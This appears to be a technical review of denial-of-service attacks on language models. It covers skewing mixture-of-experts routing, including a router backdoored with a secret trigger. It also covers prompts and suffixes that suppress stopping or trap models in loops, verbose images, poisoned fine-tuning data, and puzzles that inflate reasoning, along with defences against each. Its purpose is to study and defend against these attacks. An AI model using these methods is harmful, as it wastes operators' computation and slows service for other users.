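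The attacker has little control over which processors receive the load. Repetition concentrates routing on some set of experts, but the attacker can't choose which ones or see where the operator has placed them. If a layer's selected experts are on different processors, the load may be even or only slightly uneven. Operators who use a load balancer also move experts periodically.

Repetitive text is also easy to recognise. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. At 2,048 tokens, the attack text had a perplexity of 1.08, against 4.0 for computer code and 10.4 for ordinary conversation. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call a perplexity filter impractical, because it might reject legitimate structured text and requires running another model on every request. A second model isn't necessary, since a simple compression program can detect heavy repetition with very little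 computation. Rejecting legitimate text is a more serious problem, because real users do submit repetitive tables and logs.

### A router with a hidden trigger

An attacker who can alter the model can choose which processor to overload. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious publisher who takes a clean model, changes only its router weights, and releases the result for others to download. When a request contains a secret trigger, the router sends nearly all of the request's tokens to experts on one chosen processor. The publisher has to know in advance which experts are on that processor, which is realistic if the operator keeps the default placement. According to Huang and colleagues, two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, assign experts to GPUs in numerical order unless the operator turns on load balancing.

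The hard part is making the effect depend on the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues simply rewarded use of the target experts on triggered text, the router sent all tokens to those experts, with or without the trigger. They then split the training into stages. The first stage reduces use of the target experts on ordinary text. The second introduces the trigger and requires the target experts to be used much more on triggered text than on ordinary text. The last makes the routing of ordinary text more like the clean model's again.

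In Mixtral-8x7B, the two target experts normally receive 24.5% of assignments. After the attack, they received 23.4% on ordinary text and 94.5% on triggered text. Results were similar for two other model families.

Altering Mixtral changed its accuracy on two standard tests by at most 0.4 percentage points, but made it worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity from 9.1 to 12.2. An operator who has the original model could notice the higher perplexity, or more simply check whether the two files are identical. Neither check helps if the publisher trained the model and no clean version exists.

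### Why 49 times the work adds only 43% to the delay

Zhang and colleagues ran the altered Mixtral on four GPUs and compared triggered traffic with ordinary traffic of the same length. They estimated that the victim GPU did 49 times as much expert work as another GPU in the group. Yet the 99th-percentile time to first token rose by only 43%, and throughput fell by 14%.

Much of the gap comes from the denominator. When one GPU receives 94.5% of the assignments, the other three share the remaining 5.5%, which is less than 2% each. The factor of 49 compares the victim with a GPU that has almost nothing to do. Compared with its own balanced share of 25%, the victim's load is

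0.945 / 0.25 = 3.78 times

The expert stage is also only part of the delay. If a share q of the normal time grew in proportion to the busiest GPU's load and the rest stayed fixed, the delay would rise by a factor of 1 + q (3.78 − 1). A factor of 1.43 corresponds to a q of about 0.15. This estimate is rough because a p99 figure also includes time spent waiting in a queue.

Even within the expert stage, processing four times as many tokens can take less than four times as long. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a GPU performs one large matrix multiplication more efficiently than several small ones, so an expert that receives more tokens processes each one faster. The victim GPU also had spare capacity. Its processing units were busy 45.7% of the time under ordinary traffic and 50.4% under attack. On the comparison GPU, that share fell from 45.2% to 31.4%.

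Huang and colleagues' attack slowed Mixtral more on four GPUs, by a factor of about 1.75, even though it usually concentrates the load less. They measured batches packed with long prompts, where expert computation probably took up more of the total time. The slowdown can therefore depend more on the kind of traffic a service handles than on how completely an attacker controls the router.

### Auditing the load and repairing the router

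Zhang and colleagues tested an audit that can be run without knowing the trigger. For each group of 24 requests, it divides the busiest GPU's share of assignments by the share each GPU would have if the load were balanced, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 1.3. Ordinary traffic scored 1.04 and fully triggered traffic scored 3.78. The audit detected the attack when 30% of the traffic was triggered, with a score of 1.80, and also when 20% was. It missed the attack at 10%, where the score was 1.21.

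Missing the 10% attack is less serious than it sounds, because the busiest GPU then averaged only 21% above its balanced load. The threshold limits how far an attacker can unbalance the load unnoticed over a group of requests. False alarms may be a bigger problem. On eight GPUs, Peng and colleagues found average ratios of 1.40 to 1.45 for four ordinary workloads and 1.69 for a set of mathematics problems. They measured each layer separately, and the load totaled over all layers would be more even, but a threshold of 1.3 wouldn't suit every service.

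After an alarm, the operator can take the model out of service and retrain only the router on ordinary text with the balancing loss. On Mixtral, this cut the target experts' share on triggered text from 94.5% to 24.3%, almost exactly the clean level. The retraining took 2.8 hours, compared with 8.5 hours to build the attack. Perplexity recovered only partly, from 12.2 to 11.2, so an operator with access to a clean copy should install it instead of retraining. The test didn't include a publisher who trains the trigger to survive such a repair.

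Changing the placement would also weaken the attack. If the operator put Mixtral's two target experts on different GPUs, each GPU would get about half of the redirected assignments, and the highest load would fall from 3.78 to roughly 1.9 times the balanced share. The publisher can't prevent this after releasing the model. Zhang and colleagues exclude unknown and changing placements from their threat model, so they did not measure the effect.

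### Moving experts between processors

Operators have reasons to balance the load even without an attacker. *PROBE* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the busiest of eight GPUs exceeded 2.6 times the average load when a new kind of prompt arrived. The overloaded GPU also receives more data over the network, which delays it further. In Peng and colleagues' measurements, random tokens gave an average ratio of 2.00, higher than any real workload. An attacker can therefore get part of the effect with random input, as with sponge examples.

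DeepSeek's EPLB, a widely used load balancer, uses recent traffic to decide where to place each expert and which experts to copy. Moving an expert means moving its weights, so operators wait minutes between moves. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (Li, Wang and So, 2026) reports that DeepSeek adjusts its extra copies every ten minutes for the stage that reads prompts. The placement stays fixed between adjustments, even during an attack.

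Huang and colleagues tested their attack against placements that EPLB had derived from ordinary traffic, and then against placements derived from a mixture of ordinary and hostile traffic. They also built a defensive placement by identifying the experts that attract the most repetitive inputs and spreading those experts over different processors. The table shows their results converted into the busiest processor's load relative to a balanced share, averaged over the model's layers.

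| Model | Processors | EPLB, ordinary traffic | EPLB, after seeing the attack | Defensive placement | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

The last column is the number of processors divided by the number of active experts. With only one copy of each expert, this is the lowest load, as a multiple of the balanced share, that any arrangement can give the busiest processor, because a processor holding a favoured expert receives every token. The defensive placement reaches or comes close to this limit in most rows. It helps Qwen3 considerably on eight processors, but on 32 even a perfect arrangement leaves a load of 4 times the balanced share.

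### Copying busy experts

Copying an expert can reduce the load further, because several processors can then share its tokens. This works only if the right experts have copies and the system divides the tokens sensibly. *EasyBalance* (2026) found that, on ordinary tasks, adding eight copies to a model with 128 experts improved the balance only marginally and used substantially more memory.

Li and colleagues report that the common serving programs ignore load when they choose between copies of an expert. vLLM chooses by the token's position in the batch, and SGLang picks at random. In their study of 64 GPUs generating text, the GPUs spent 21% of their reserved time on expert work with a placement fitted to average traffic, against 24% with the default, because the fitted placement put copies of the two busiest experts on the same GPU. Dividing the tokens optimally at every step would have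 raised the share to 29%.

Newer systems rebalance much more often. *UltraEP* (2026) does so at every layer for every small batch. Peng and colleagues' system copies busy experts to less busy GPUs while the layer is running. In a simulation on recorded traffic, it removed 98 to 99% of the excess load. On eight GPUs, the average ratio fell from 1.44 to 1.006, while a fixed set of copies left it at 1.06 to 1.07. A fixed set is thus nearly as good when traffic patterns are stable. Rapid copying should help more against an attacker, who can shift the load to experts that were lightly loaded a moment earlier.

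Rapid copying also has limits. In its standard configuration, Peng and colleagues' system copies at most four experts from any one GPU per layer, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses six experts per token. If an attack made every token choose six experts on the same GPU, the system could share out the work of only four of them. With eight GPUs, that GPU would still have 2.7 times its balanced load, compared with 8 times without copying.

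Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing a successful attack. They simulated routing on eight GPUs that sent up to 95% of tokens to a single expert. Ordinary expert parallelism became up to 4.6 times slower than with balanced routing, and memory use on the busiest GPU rose up to fourfold, which could crash a server. Their method sends the excess tokens, along with the expert's weights, to the least busy GPUs. It ran up to about six times as fast as ordinary expert parallelism in the most extreme case and kept memory use nearly constant. The routing was artificial, but the method depends only on how many tokens each expert receives, so it should respond the same way to hostile text.

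### Limiting what each expert accepts

An operator can also refuse the excess work. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, give every expert a maximum number of tokens:

C = γ × (t k / N)

Here t is the number of tokens in the batch, and the expression in brackets is an expert's balanced share. C is an admission cap, so when the router sends more than C tokens to an expert, the expert processes only C of them and the rest skip it.

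In the earlier example, each of the eight experts has a balanced share of 256 assignments, so with γ = 2 an expert accepts at most 512. If the router picks the same two experts for all 1,024 tokens and one processor holds both, the cap reduces that processor's load from 2,048 assignments to 1,024, or from four times its balanced load to twice. The cap guarantees that no input can push a processor's load above γ times its balanced share, wherever the experts are, while periodic rebalancing and extra copies don't guarantee this.

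The loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic depends on γ and on which tokens an expert rejects. He and colleagues measured average accuracy over eight standard tests, starting from 64.0% with no limit. When experts rejected the tokens with the lowest router scores, accuracy stayed at 64.0% with γ = 2 and fell to 63.1% with γ = 1.5. When they rejected whichever tokens came last, accuracy fell to 60.8% with γ = 2 and 55.1% with γ = 1.5. In the OLMoE model, a limit made the expert layers 30% faster and reduced performance by 0.9%.

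These experiments didn't include an attack. An attack would keep the favoured experts at their limit all the time, and in a batch shared by several users, the rejected tokens could then belong to another user and affect that user's answer. He et al. apply the limit separately to the tokens that start on each device, which would confine this effect to users whose requests share a device with the attacker's.

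## Attacks that lengthen a model's output

An attacker can make a language model produce far more tokens than a request needs. Such attacks have increased computation much more than attacks that overload a model's experts, which make each batch of tokens take longer to process.

### Generating text one token at a time

A language model processes its whole input at once but runs again for each token it outputs. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token, and the system picks the next token according to these probabilities.

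In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured time and energy use on four open models, varying input and output length separately up to 1,024 tokens. Time and energy stayed nearly constant as the input grew, but rose almost in proportion to output length. Over much longer texts, they rise somewhat faster than proportionally, because the work at each step also grows with the amount of text already in the context.

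Let p_i be the probability that the output ends at step i, if it hasn't ended already. The chance that generation continues past step n is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If the stop probability has the same value p at every step, the mean length is 1/p. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% then raises the mean from 100 tokens to 1,000. With an output limit of L tokens, the mean is

(1 − (1 − p)^L) / p

Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same cut raises the mean only to 641, and a further cut to 0.01% raises it to 973.

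In practice, the probability that a model stops at a given step is usually tiny in the middle of a sentence and high once an answer is complete. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which studied models that take images as input, found that a token's part of speech strongly affects how likely the model is to stop.

### One altered word in a translation

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, searched for small edits that delay the end-of-sequence token in translation models. Their white-box attack finds the input token with the most influence on

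f(x) = (1/n) Σ (p_i^eos + p_i^out)

Here n is the number of output tokens, p_i^eos is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at step i, and p_i^out is the probability of the token the model currently outputs at that step. Lowering p_i^out changes the translation, and the earlier words in a translation affect when the model stops. The attack then tries many edits to the influential token and keeps the one that gives the longest output. Finding one edit took 16 to 19 seconds on average.

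The table shows the delay on an ordinary processor after one edit, divided by the delay for the original sentence.

| System | Output limit | One character added | One token replaced | One word replaced, same sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 8.6 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Google T5 | 200 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that delay increased by 85% to 3,153%. That range leaves out two smaller results for AllenAI's system, where adding one character raised the delay by 27% and replacing one token raised it by 49%. The largest increase was on the system with the highest limit on output length. Replacing two tokens made T5's output 4.3 times its ordinary length, and replacing a third did not lengthen it further, which suggests that it had reached the limit.

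Chen and colleagues also examined the settings of 1,455 public translation models. Of these, 1,370 limited output to a maximum of between 500 and 600 tokens, and none of the configuration files they collected set a time limit. They argue that lowering the token limit is impractical because translations vary so much in length. In a collection of United Nations documents, half of the Russian translations from Chinese were at least 42 tokens long, so a limit of 42 would cut many of them short. But the longest translation in any of the five language pairs they list was 180 tokens. A limit of 200 would have left all of these translations intact and held an attacker to less than half the usual maximum length.

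The effect was larger in a test on a phone. Translating a sentence 300 times with T5 used less than 1% of the battery, while translating it as many times with one character added used 30%. Longer output alone doesn't explain this difference of more than thirtyfold. The original sentence has 29 words, so a complete translation should take at least a few dozen tokens, and extending it to T5's 200-token limit would make it perhaps five times as long.

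As a defence, Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal representation that a translation model computes before it generates any output. The classifier recognised altered sentences with at least 87% accuracy, and usually close to 100%, while adding less than 1% to the running time. They trained and tested it on edits from the same attack, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

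*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the attack to nine systems, including models that complete sentences and write code, and added a black-box version that finds the influential tokens without gradients. On average across inputs, a single edit raised delay by 325% to 3,244%, depending on the system.

### Suppressing the end-of-sequence token

Small edits work less well on newer language models, which are more robust to typing errors. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a prompt from scratch, usually 32 tokens long.

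Because a prompt consists of discrete tokens, their white-box attack, Engorgio, assigns adjustable weights to all possible tokens at every position, in both the prompt and the output that should follow. It feeds the model a weighted blend of tokens and follows the gradient to minimise

Σ p_i^eos + λ × (mismatch between the text and the model's own predictions)

The sum penalises the end-of-sequence token at every position, because the attacker can't know where the model would otherwise stop. The second term favours text the model is likely to write. Without it, the low stop probabilities might belong to a continuation the model never produces. At the end, the attacker keeps only the prompt.

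Engorgio prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer than ordinary ones, and on most of the 13 models tested, the outputs usually reached the length limit. On models tuned to follow instructions, the effect depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. On one such model, Samantha, 90% of outputs reached a 1,024-token limit at a temperature of 0.1, but only 24% did at 0.7. Higher temperatures make unexpected tokens more likely, and a single one can lead the output back towards a normal ending. On two other models, adding to the prompt a plain request for a long answer restored much of the effect.

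Dong and colleagues also attacked a service they had set up on rented hardware. When one user in ten sent Engorgio prompts, the others waited much longer for answers, mostly because their requests queued for longer. Larger services may be less exposed. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that attacks on output length are largely ineffective against modern serving systems, and attribute this to system-level optimisations.

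### Trapping a model in a loop

Keeping the stop probability low becomes harder as the output grows. A constant stop probability has to be about 1 in 10,000 for a 90% chance of reaching 1,024 tokens, and about 1 in 78,000 for the same chance of reaching 8,192. The prompt also makes up a shrinking share of the text the model uses to predict the next token.

A model in a repetition loop is unlikely to end its output, because each repetition makes the next one more likely, until the tokens in the loop have nearly all the probability and the end-of-sequence token has almost none. Li and colleagues observed this by measuring the entropy of each prediction, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. Repeating a phrase more than three times in plain input brought the entropy close to zero. In models tuned for conversation, repetition in the user's message had little effect, but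 a few repetitions in the model's own earlier answer had the same effect as in plain input.

The attacker therefore has to make the model begin repeating. LoopLLM, Li and colleagues' attack, appends a 30-token suffix to an ordinary request and adjusts it to minimise

−(1/N) Σ_i log Σ_j P_i(t_j)

where N is the output length, t_j are the tokens of a short repeating segment, and P_i(t_j) is the probability of token t_j at output position i. The objective rewards any of these tokens at any position, which is easier to achieve than a particular long output.

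On Llama2-13B with a limit of 8,192 tokens, ordinary requests produced an average of 298 tokens, compared with 7,439 for LoopLLM, 1,497 for LLMEffiChecker and 461 for Engorgio. Li and colleagues suspect that Engorgio did poorly because it was designed for text completion, while their tests used the chat format. On two models without that format, Engorgio reached more than 80% of a 1,024-token limit. But Dong and colleagues had included each model's chat format in their optimisation, so differences in the models or the temperature may also have contributed.

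LoopLLM is weaker when the attacker can't access the target's weights. With output limited to 2,048 tokens, suffixes optimised on two sizes of Llama 3 raised the average output of DeepSeek-V3 from 341 to 927 tokens and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 437 to 894. Li and colleagues report success on 43% and 37% of requests respectively, but their definition is generous, since a request counts as a success if more than two of 16 attempts reach the limit.

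Loops of a single token are easy to interrupt. When Li and colleagues stopped generation after too many identical tokens in a row, the average output on Llama3-8B fell from 981 tokens to 439. The same rule barely shortened outputs that looped a five-token phrase, from an average of 887 tokens to 872, but a check for repeated phrases might catch those.

### Why loops sustain themselves

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes loops from output that stays relevant to the task but runs far longer than is useful. In a loop, the original task no longer has much influence on the text, and there may be no natural ending. When the output stays relevant, the model can still stop normally, so the attacker has to give it a lot to write about.

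Their survey describes several explanations of loops. One involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps a model reuse names and patterns from its context, but once the text has repeated, it also makes another repetition more likely. Studies of individual neurons support this explanation. They found that middle layers detect the repeated pattern and later layers strengthen the tendency to copy it.

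Another explanation is that models repeat themselves when uncertain, because copying earlier text is a relatively safe prediction when no continuation seems plausible. Training may also contribute, because the standard objective rewards predicting the next token and doesn't directly penalise repetition over a long output. These explanations are compatible, since uncertainty could start a loop that copying then sustains. Long answers that stay on task are less well understood, partly because they are hard to distinguish from ordinary thorough answers.

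### Requests that look ordinary

AutoDoS, a black-box attack introduced in *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), lengthens output without creating a loop. It uses one language model to expand a question into many separate sub-questions that each call for a detailed answer, then revises the wording according to how fully a target model responds. It also disguises how long the answer will be.

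The average output reached each model's limit, which was 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and 8,192 for two smaller open models. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler prompts, taken from earlier work, that asked for tasks such as counting, repetition or long code. On GPT-4o-mini, these produced between 112 and 3,395 tokens on average, depending on the task.

The 250× increase in delay reported in the paper's abstract is the highest of four results. AutoDoS increased Ministral's time per request from 0.59 seconds to 147, a factor of 251, but Gemma's only from 4.6 seconds to 94, a factor of 20. The factors differ mostly because Ministral was about eight times as fast as Gemma before the attack, whereas their times under attack differed by a factor of only about 1.6.

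*NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) questions whether attackers need optimised text. It introduces a collection of readable instructions that set impractical and pointless tasks. People chose the first examples, and several language model agents produced more. The instructions consistently caused excessive generation in a wide range of open and commercial models. Combining them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, strengthened the effect.

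Earlier studies had made natural-language prompts look ineffective at lengthening output. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, requests for a longer answer shortened Samantha's average output from 232 tokens to 82. Li and colleagues found an increase on Llama2-13B, but only from 298 tokens to 541. AutoDoS and NaturalSloth worked much better, probably because they set tasks that need a long answer, whereas these baselines only asked for one.

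For an attacker without access to a model's weights, ordinary-looking text therefore seems at least as practical as an optimised string. It needs no gradients, doesn't depend on another model's peculiarities, and avoids filters that reject improbable text. Li and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 69 for ordinary requests, 4,122 for LLMEffiChecker's prompts and 6,728 for Engorgio's. Optimised strings still have an advantage in white-box attacks, where LoopLLM can add a short suffix to almost any request and make the model's answer to a simple question reach the output limit.

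Readable attacks also make it harder to say what counts as an attack. A legitimate request for a detailed manual also produces thousands of tokens, and compared with other such requests, an attacker's prompt may have an amplification factor close to 1. The attacker differs in intending to waste computation, which an operator can't determine from the length of the answer.

### What the reported factors measure

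When nearly every attacked output reaches the limit, the amplification factor in tokens is close to

output limit / ordinary output length

The table compares this ratio with the measured factor for several white-box attacks. Engorgio's lengths include its 32-token prompt.

| Attack and model | Output limit | Ordinary length | Length under attack | Measured factor | Limit / ordinary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
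| Engorgio, LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 819 | 1,024 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| LoopLLM, Llama3-1B | 1,024 | 294 | 1,024 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| LoopLLM, Mistral-7B | 2,048 | 248 | 1,700 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| LoopLLM, Llama3-8B | 4,096 | 353 | 3,892 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| LoopLLM, Llama2-13B | 8,192 | 298 | 7,439 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

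Engorgio's range of "2 to 13 times" thus depends more on the output limits and the length of the models' usual answers than on the strength of the attack. On Samantha, the factor tripled when Dong and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. LoopLLM's factor of 25 on Llama2-13B likewise doesn't mean that the attack worked better there than on Llama3-1B, where it always reached the limit.

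To compare two attacks, researchers need to run them on the same model with the same output limit and report how often each attack reaches it. An operator can estimate the largest factor by which an attack could lengthen the output by dividing the limit by the average length of ordinary answers. Among the ten most downloaded models in Feng and colleagues' study, default limits ranged from 50 tokens for GPT-2 to 4,096 for StableBeluga-7B.

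### Images that produce long descriptions

A vision-language model takes an image as well as text, so an attacker can also lengthen its answer by changing the pixels. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) presents an attack that optimises small pixel changes for each image. The attack lengthened answers more than sponge examples did, and more than an earlier attack designed for smaller captioning models.

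*LingoLoop Attack* compares verbose images with unaltered photographs. On one standard collection, the model InstructBLIP wrote 86 tokens for an ordinary photograph and 332 for a verbose image, or 3.9 times as many. Delay rose by a factor of 3.6 and energy use by a factor of 2.9. Random noise had almost no effect. On photographs from ImageNet, the number of tokens rose by a factor of 6.2. The original paper reported an average of only 140 tokens for verbose images on InstructBLIP, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the test settings.

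LingoLoop lengthens output by accounting for how parts of speech affect the probability that the model stops, and by trying to keep the model repeating the same sentence patterns.

These attacks require access to a model's gradients, although images made for one model can also work on others. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024) extends the method to video and found that transferred samples still lengthened output, but less than samples made for the target model. Two later attacks, VLMInferSlow and EO-VLM, need only black-box access. Zhang and colleagues' survey also describes a method that makes a model generate invisible tokens, so a user could see a normal answer while the server does much more computation.

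### Poisoned data, planted documents and flipped bits

Training strongly affects when a model stops. Dong and colleagues suggest that some instruction-tuned models give short answers because their developers truncated the training examples, in one case at 512 tokens. Denial-of-service poisoning exploits this by adding fine-tuning examples that teach the model to produce overlong output. The attack suits someone who supplies data to a company that trains its own version of a model. The company could look for unusually long or repetitive examples before training and compare output lengths afterwards, but the comparison could miss a backdoor, which would leave ordinary answers at their normal length.

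Published attacks that plant text in retrieved documents mostly aim to lengthen the hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers. In these attacks, the user asking the question did not plant the text, so blocking users who cause long outputs would punish the victims.

BitHydra lengthens output by flipping bits in a model's stored weights. The attacker must tamper with the server's memory, which is much harder than sending a prompt. But every user of the server shares those weights, so after one attack, ordinary requests can run too long until the operator reloads a clean copy of the model.

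## Attacks that lengthen a model's reasoning

A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and users often see only the answer. An attacker who prolongs the reasoning can therefore waste a lot of computation while the answer stays short and correct.

### How a reasoning model decides when to stop

The model outputs a marker between its reasoning and its answer. The model's predictions determine when this marker appears, as they do for the end-of-sequence token, unless the output reaches a limit first. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) explain in *OVERTHINK* that a model reasons for longer when it judges a task to be difficult or has little confidence in its response. Long reasoning helps partly because the model can backtrack, detecting an error and returning to the last correct step.

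As a simplified example, suppose a model retries a problem until it accepts the result, using 500 tokens per attempt and accepting each result with probability a. The expected length is then 500 / a tokens. A model that accepts half of its attempts uses 1,000 tokens on average, and one that accepts one in twenty uses 10,000. An attacker can therefore lengthen the reasoning just by making the model reject its results more often.

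Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate what a request costs the provider by

C ≈ κ (L_in + L_r + L_out)

where L_in, L_r and L_out are the numbers of input, reasoning and answer tokens, and κ is the cost per token. Only L_in is known when the request arrives.

Developers who use a model through a provider's API pay for all these tokens, including reasoning that the provider hides from them. Hidden reasoning makes the bill hard to check, and *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) audits providers for inflated token counts. People with free or fixed-price chatbot accounts don't pay per token, so the company running the service covers the extra cost.

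The provider can't easily predict L_r from the question. Kumar and colleagues found that three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple Sudoku puzzle, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suspect that the longest reasoning comes from tasks with many small steps that the model can check, because each check gives it a chance to backtrack.

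As with long answers, long reasoning doesn't prove that a request is wasteful. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for school students, and 21,538 on puzzles designed to waste computation. Some of those puzzles may have no solution, but finding that out can require the computation the provider wants to avoid.

### Overthinking without an attacker

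Reasoning models often generate needlessly long reasoning on ordinary questions, which *Chatter Attack* (2026) and other papers call overthinking. Liu and colleagues measured token use on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Two models without a reasoning stage averaged 48 and 195 tokens per question, while eight reasoning models averaged between 401 and 4,464.

Models can waste more computation when a question has no answer. Fan and colleagues (2025) removed necessary facts from mathematics problems and found that reasoning models tended to repeat the same reasoning instead of declining to answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues compared such problems with their own attack in *Inducing Overthink* (2026). The table gives the average output length in tokens for simple arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) and competition problems (MATH).

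| Model | Problems | Unaltered | Premise missing | Wang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Arithmetic | 202 | 2,319 | 3,589 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Competition | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Arithmetic | 634 | 2,231 | 5,447 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Competition | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 |
| o3 | Arithmetic | 239 | 620 | 3,346 |
| o3 | Competition | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 |
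| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Arithmetic | 455 | 380 | 594 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Competition | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 |

Removing a premise made DeepSeek-R1's output about 12 times as long, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's output on the arithmetic problems was slightly shorter than usual.

Repeated self-checking is a likely cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that models recheck their work because reinforcement learning has rewarded them for it. A check eventually succeeds if the problem has a solution, but no check can really succeed if a premise is missing, which corresponds to a very small value of *a* in the calculation above.

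### Breaking a problem's logic

Wang and colleagues' attack automates this kind of damage with a genetic algorithm. It splits each of ten problems into premises and a final question, then swaps questions or premises between problems and adds or deletes premises at random. Over five generations, it favours the versions with the highest score,

f = α × (length of the reasoning) + (1 − α) × (number of hesitation words)

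after putting both quantities on a common scale. The second term rewards signs that the model is doubting itself, and an attacker can compute it only if the service shows the reasoning. In one test on competition problems, α = 0.7 gave an average output of 18,315 tokens and length alone gave 6,258, although chance can account for part of such a gap in so small a search.

The 26.1-fold increase reported in the paper's abstract is the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's longest output under attack (12,206 tokens) to its longest on unaltered competition problems (467 tokens). Its average output grew 25-fold, but the other three models' averages grew only 3.6- to 4.2-fold. Missing premises alone explain much of these increases, since on competition problems the search led to only 1.4 to 2.0 times as many tokens as leaving out a fact did.

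The attacker needs about 60 queries and no access to the model's internals. If each query to DeepSeek-R1 produced 8,817 tokens, the search would cost a little over a dollar at mid-2025 prices. The attacker can also run the search on a small open model. Arithmetic problems evolved on Qwen3-14B made the four larger models' outputs 2.3 to 8.1 times as long.

### A generator of short puzzles

Liu and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to write new problems instead of damaging existing ones. Their attack, ReasoningBomb, produces short puzzles in ordinary language.

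The generator is trained to write puzzles that lengthen the victim's reasoning, but measuring that length directly takes longer as the attack improves. Over seven queries of increasing strength, the response time rose from 23 to 191 seconds. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the length from a local model's internal state after it reads the puzzle, before it generates anything. They report about 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. The correlation with the real length was 0.75 on the training puzzles and 0.56 on both new puzzles and a different model. This is accurate enough for training, which mainly depends on how eight candidate puzzles compare with each other. A second reward encourages variety, because early versions of the generator kept writing nearly the same puzzle.

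The table shows the results for three limits on puzzle length, averaged over ten models. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Prompts | Mean prompt length | Mean output | Output divided by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb, up to 128 tokens | 60 | 17,096 | 286.7 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 256 tokens | 181 | 18,759 | 103.7 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 512 tokens | 375 | 17,570 | 46.8 |
| Puzzles from Qwen3-8B before training | 170 | 12,201 | 71.6 |
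| OverThink's decoy problem | 1,355 | 7,928 | 5.9 |

The last column compares the output's length with that of the attacker's own prompt, so it differs from the amplification factor defined earlier, which uses the output for an ordinary request as the baseline. Legitimate questions can also have high ratios, such as 96.6 for AIME 2024 problems. ReasoningBomb's shortest puzzles have three times that ratio but produced only 1.4 times as many tokens as the AIME problems. Most of the difference in ratio comes from the puzzles' shorter prompts. The paper's abstract takes its two headline numbers from different rows, with the 18,759 tokens coming from the second and the ratio of 286.7 from the first.

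The claimed "6–7×" increase in tokens is a real amplification factor, but its denominator is the unweighted average of two sets of benign questions. SimpleQA averages 1,158 tokens per question, and SimpleBench, a small set of trick questions, averages 4,267. The 256-token version's amplification factor is 16 against SimpleQA alone, 4.4 against SimpleBench alone, and 1.6 against AIME 2024.

Training contributed less than one might infer from these numbers. Liu and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, for difficult puzzles, and the same ten models used an average of 13,904 tokens when responding to them. ReasoningBomb's best version raised that average by 35%.

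The attack works on commercial models without access to their weights. It drew 24,701 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21,646 from Gemini 3 Pro and 6,783 from GPT-5, 1.9 to 3.1 times as many as AIME problems did. These comparisons rest on only 15 puzzles and three AIME problems per model, because Liu and colleagues limited their use of commercial services. An attacker has to train the puzzle generator once, on hardware that can also run a 32-billion-parameter model, and can then produce puzzles cheaply. The puzzles look like ordinary requests, and two detectors together flagged fewer than 2% of them.

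### Searching with only the output length

ThinkTrap, which Li, Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, searches for a short string of tokens that produces a long output. It uses only the length of each output as feedback, and needs no puzzle or training run.

The difficulty is the size of the search space. Language models represent each token as a vector of thousands of numbers, so a 100-token prompt has over 400,000 values to adjust. ThinkTrap searches over a much shorter vector z, and expands it with a fixed random matrix A:

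E = A z

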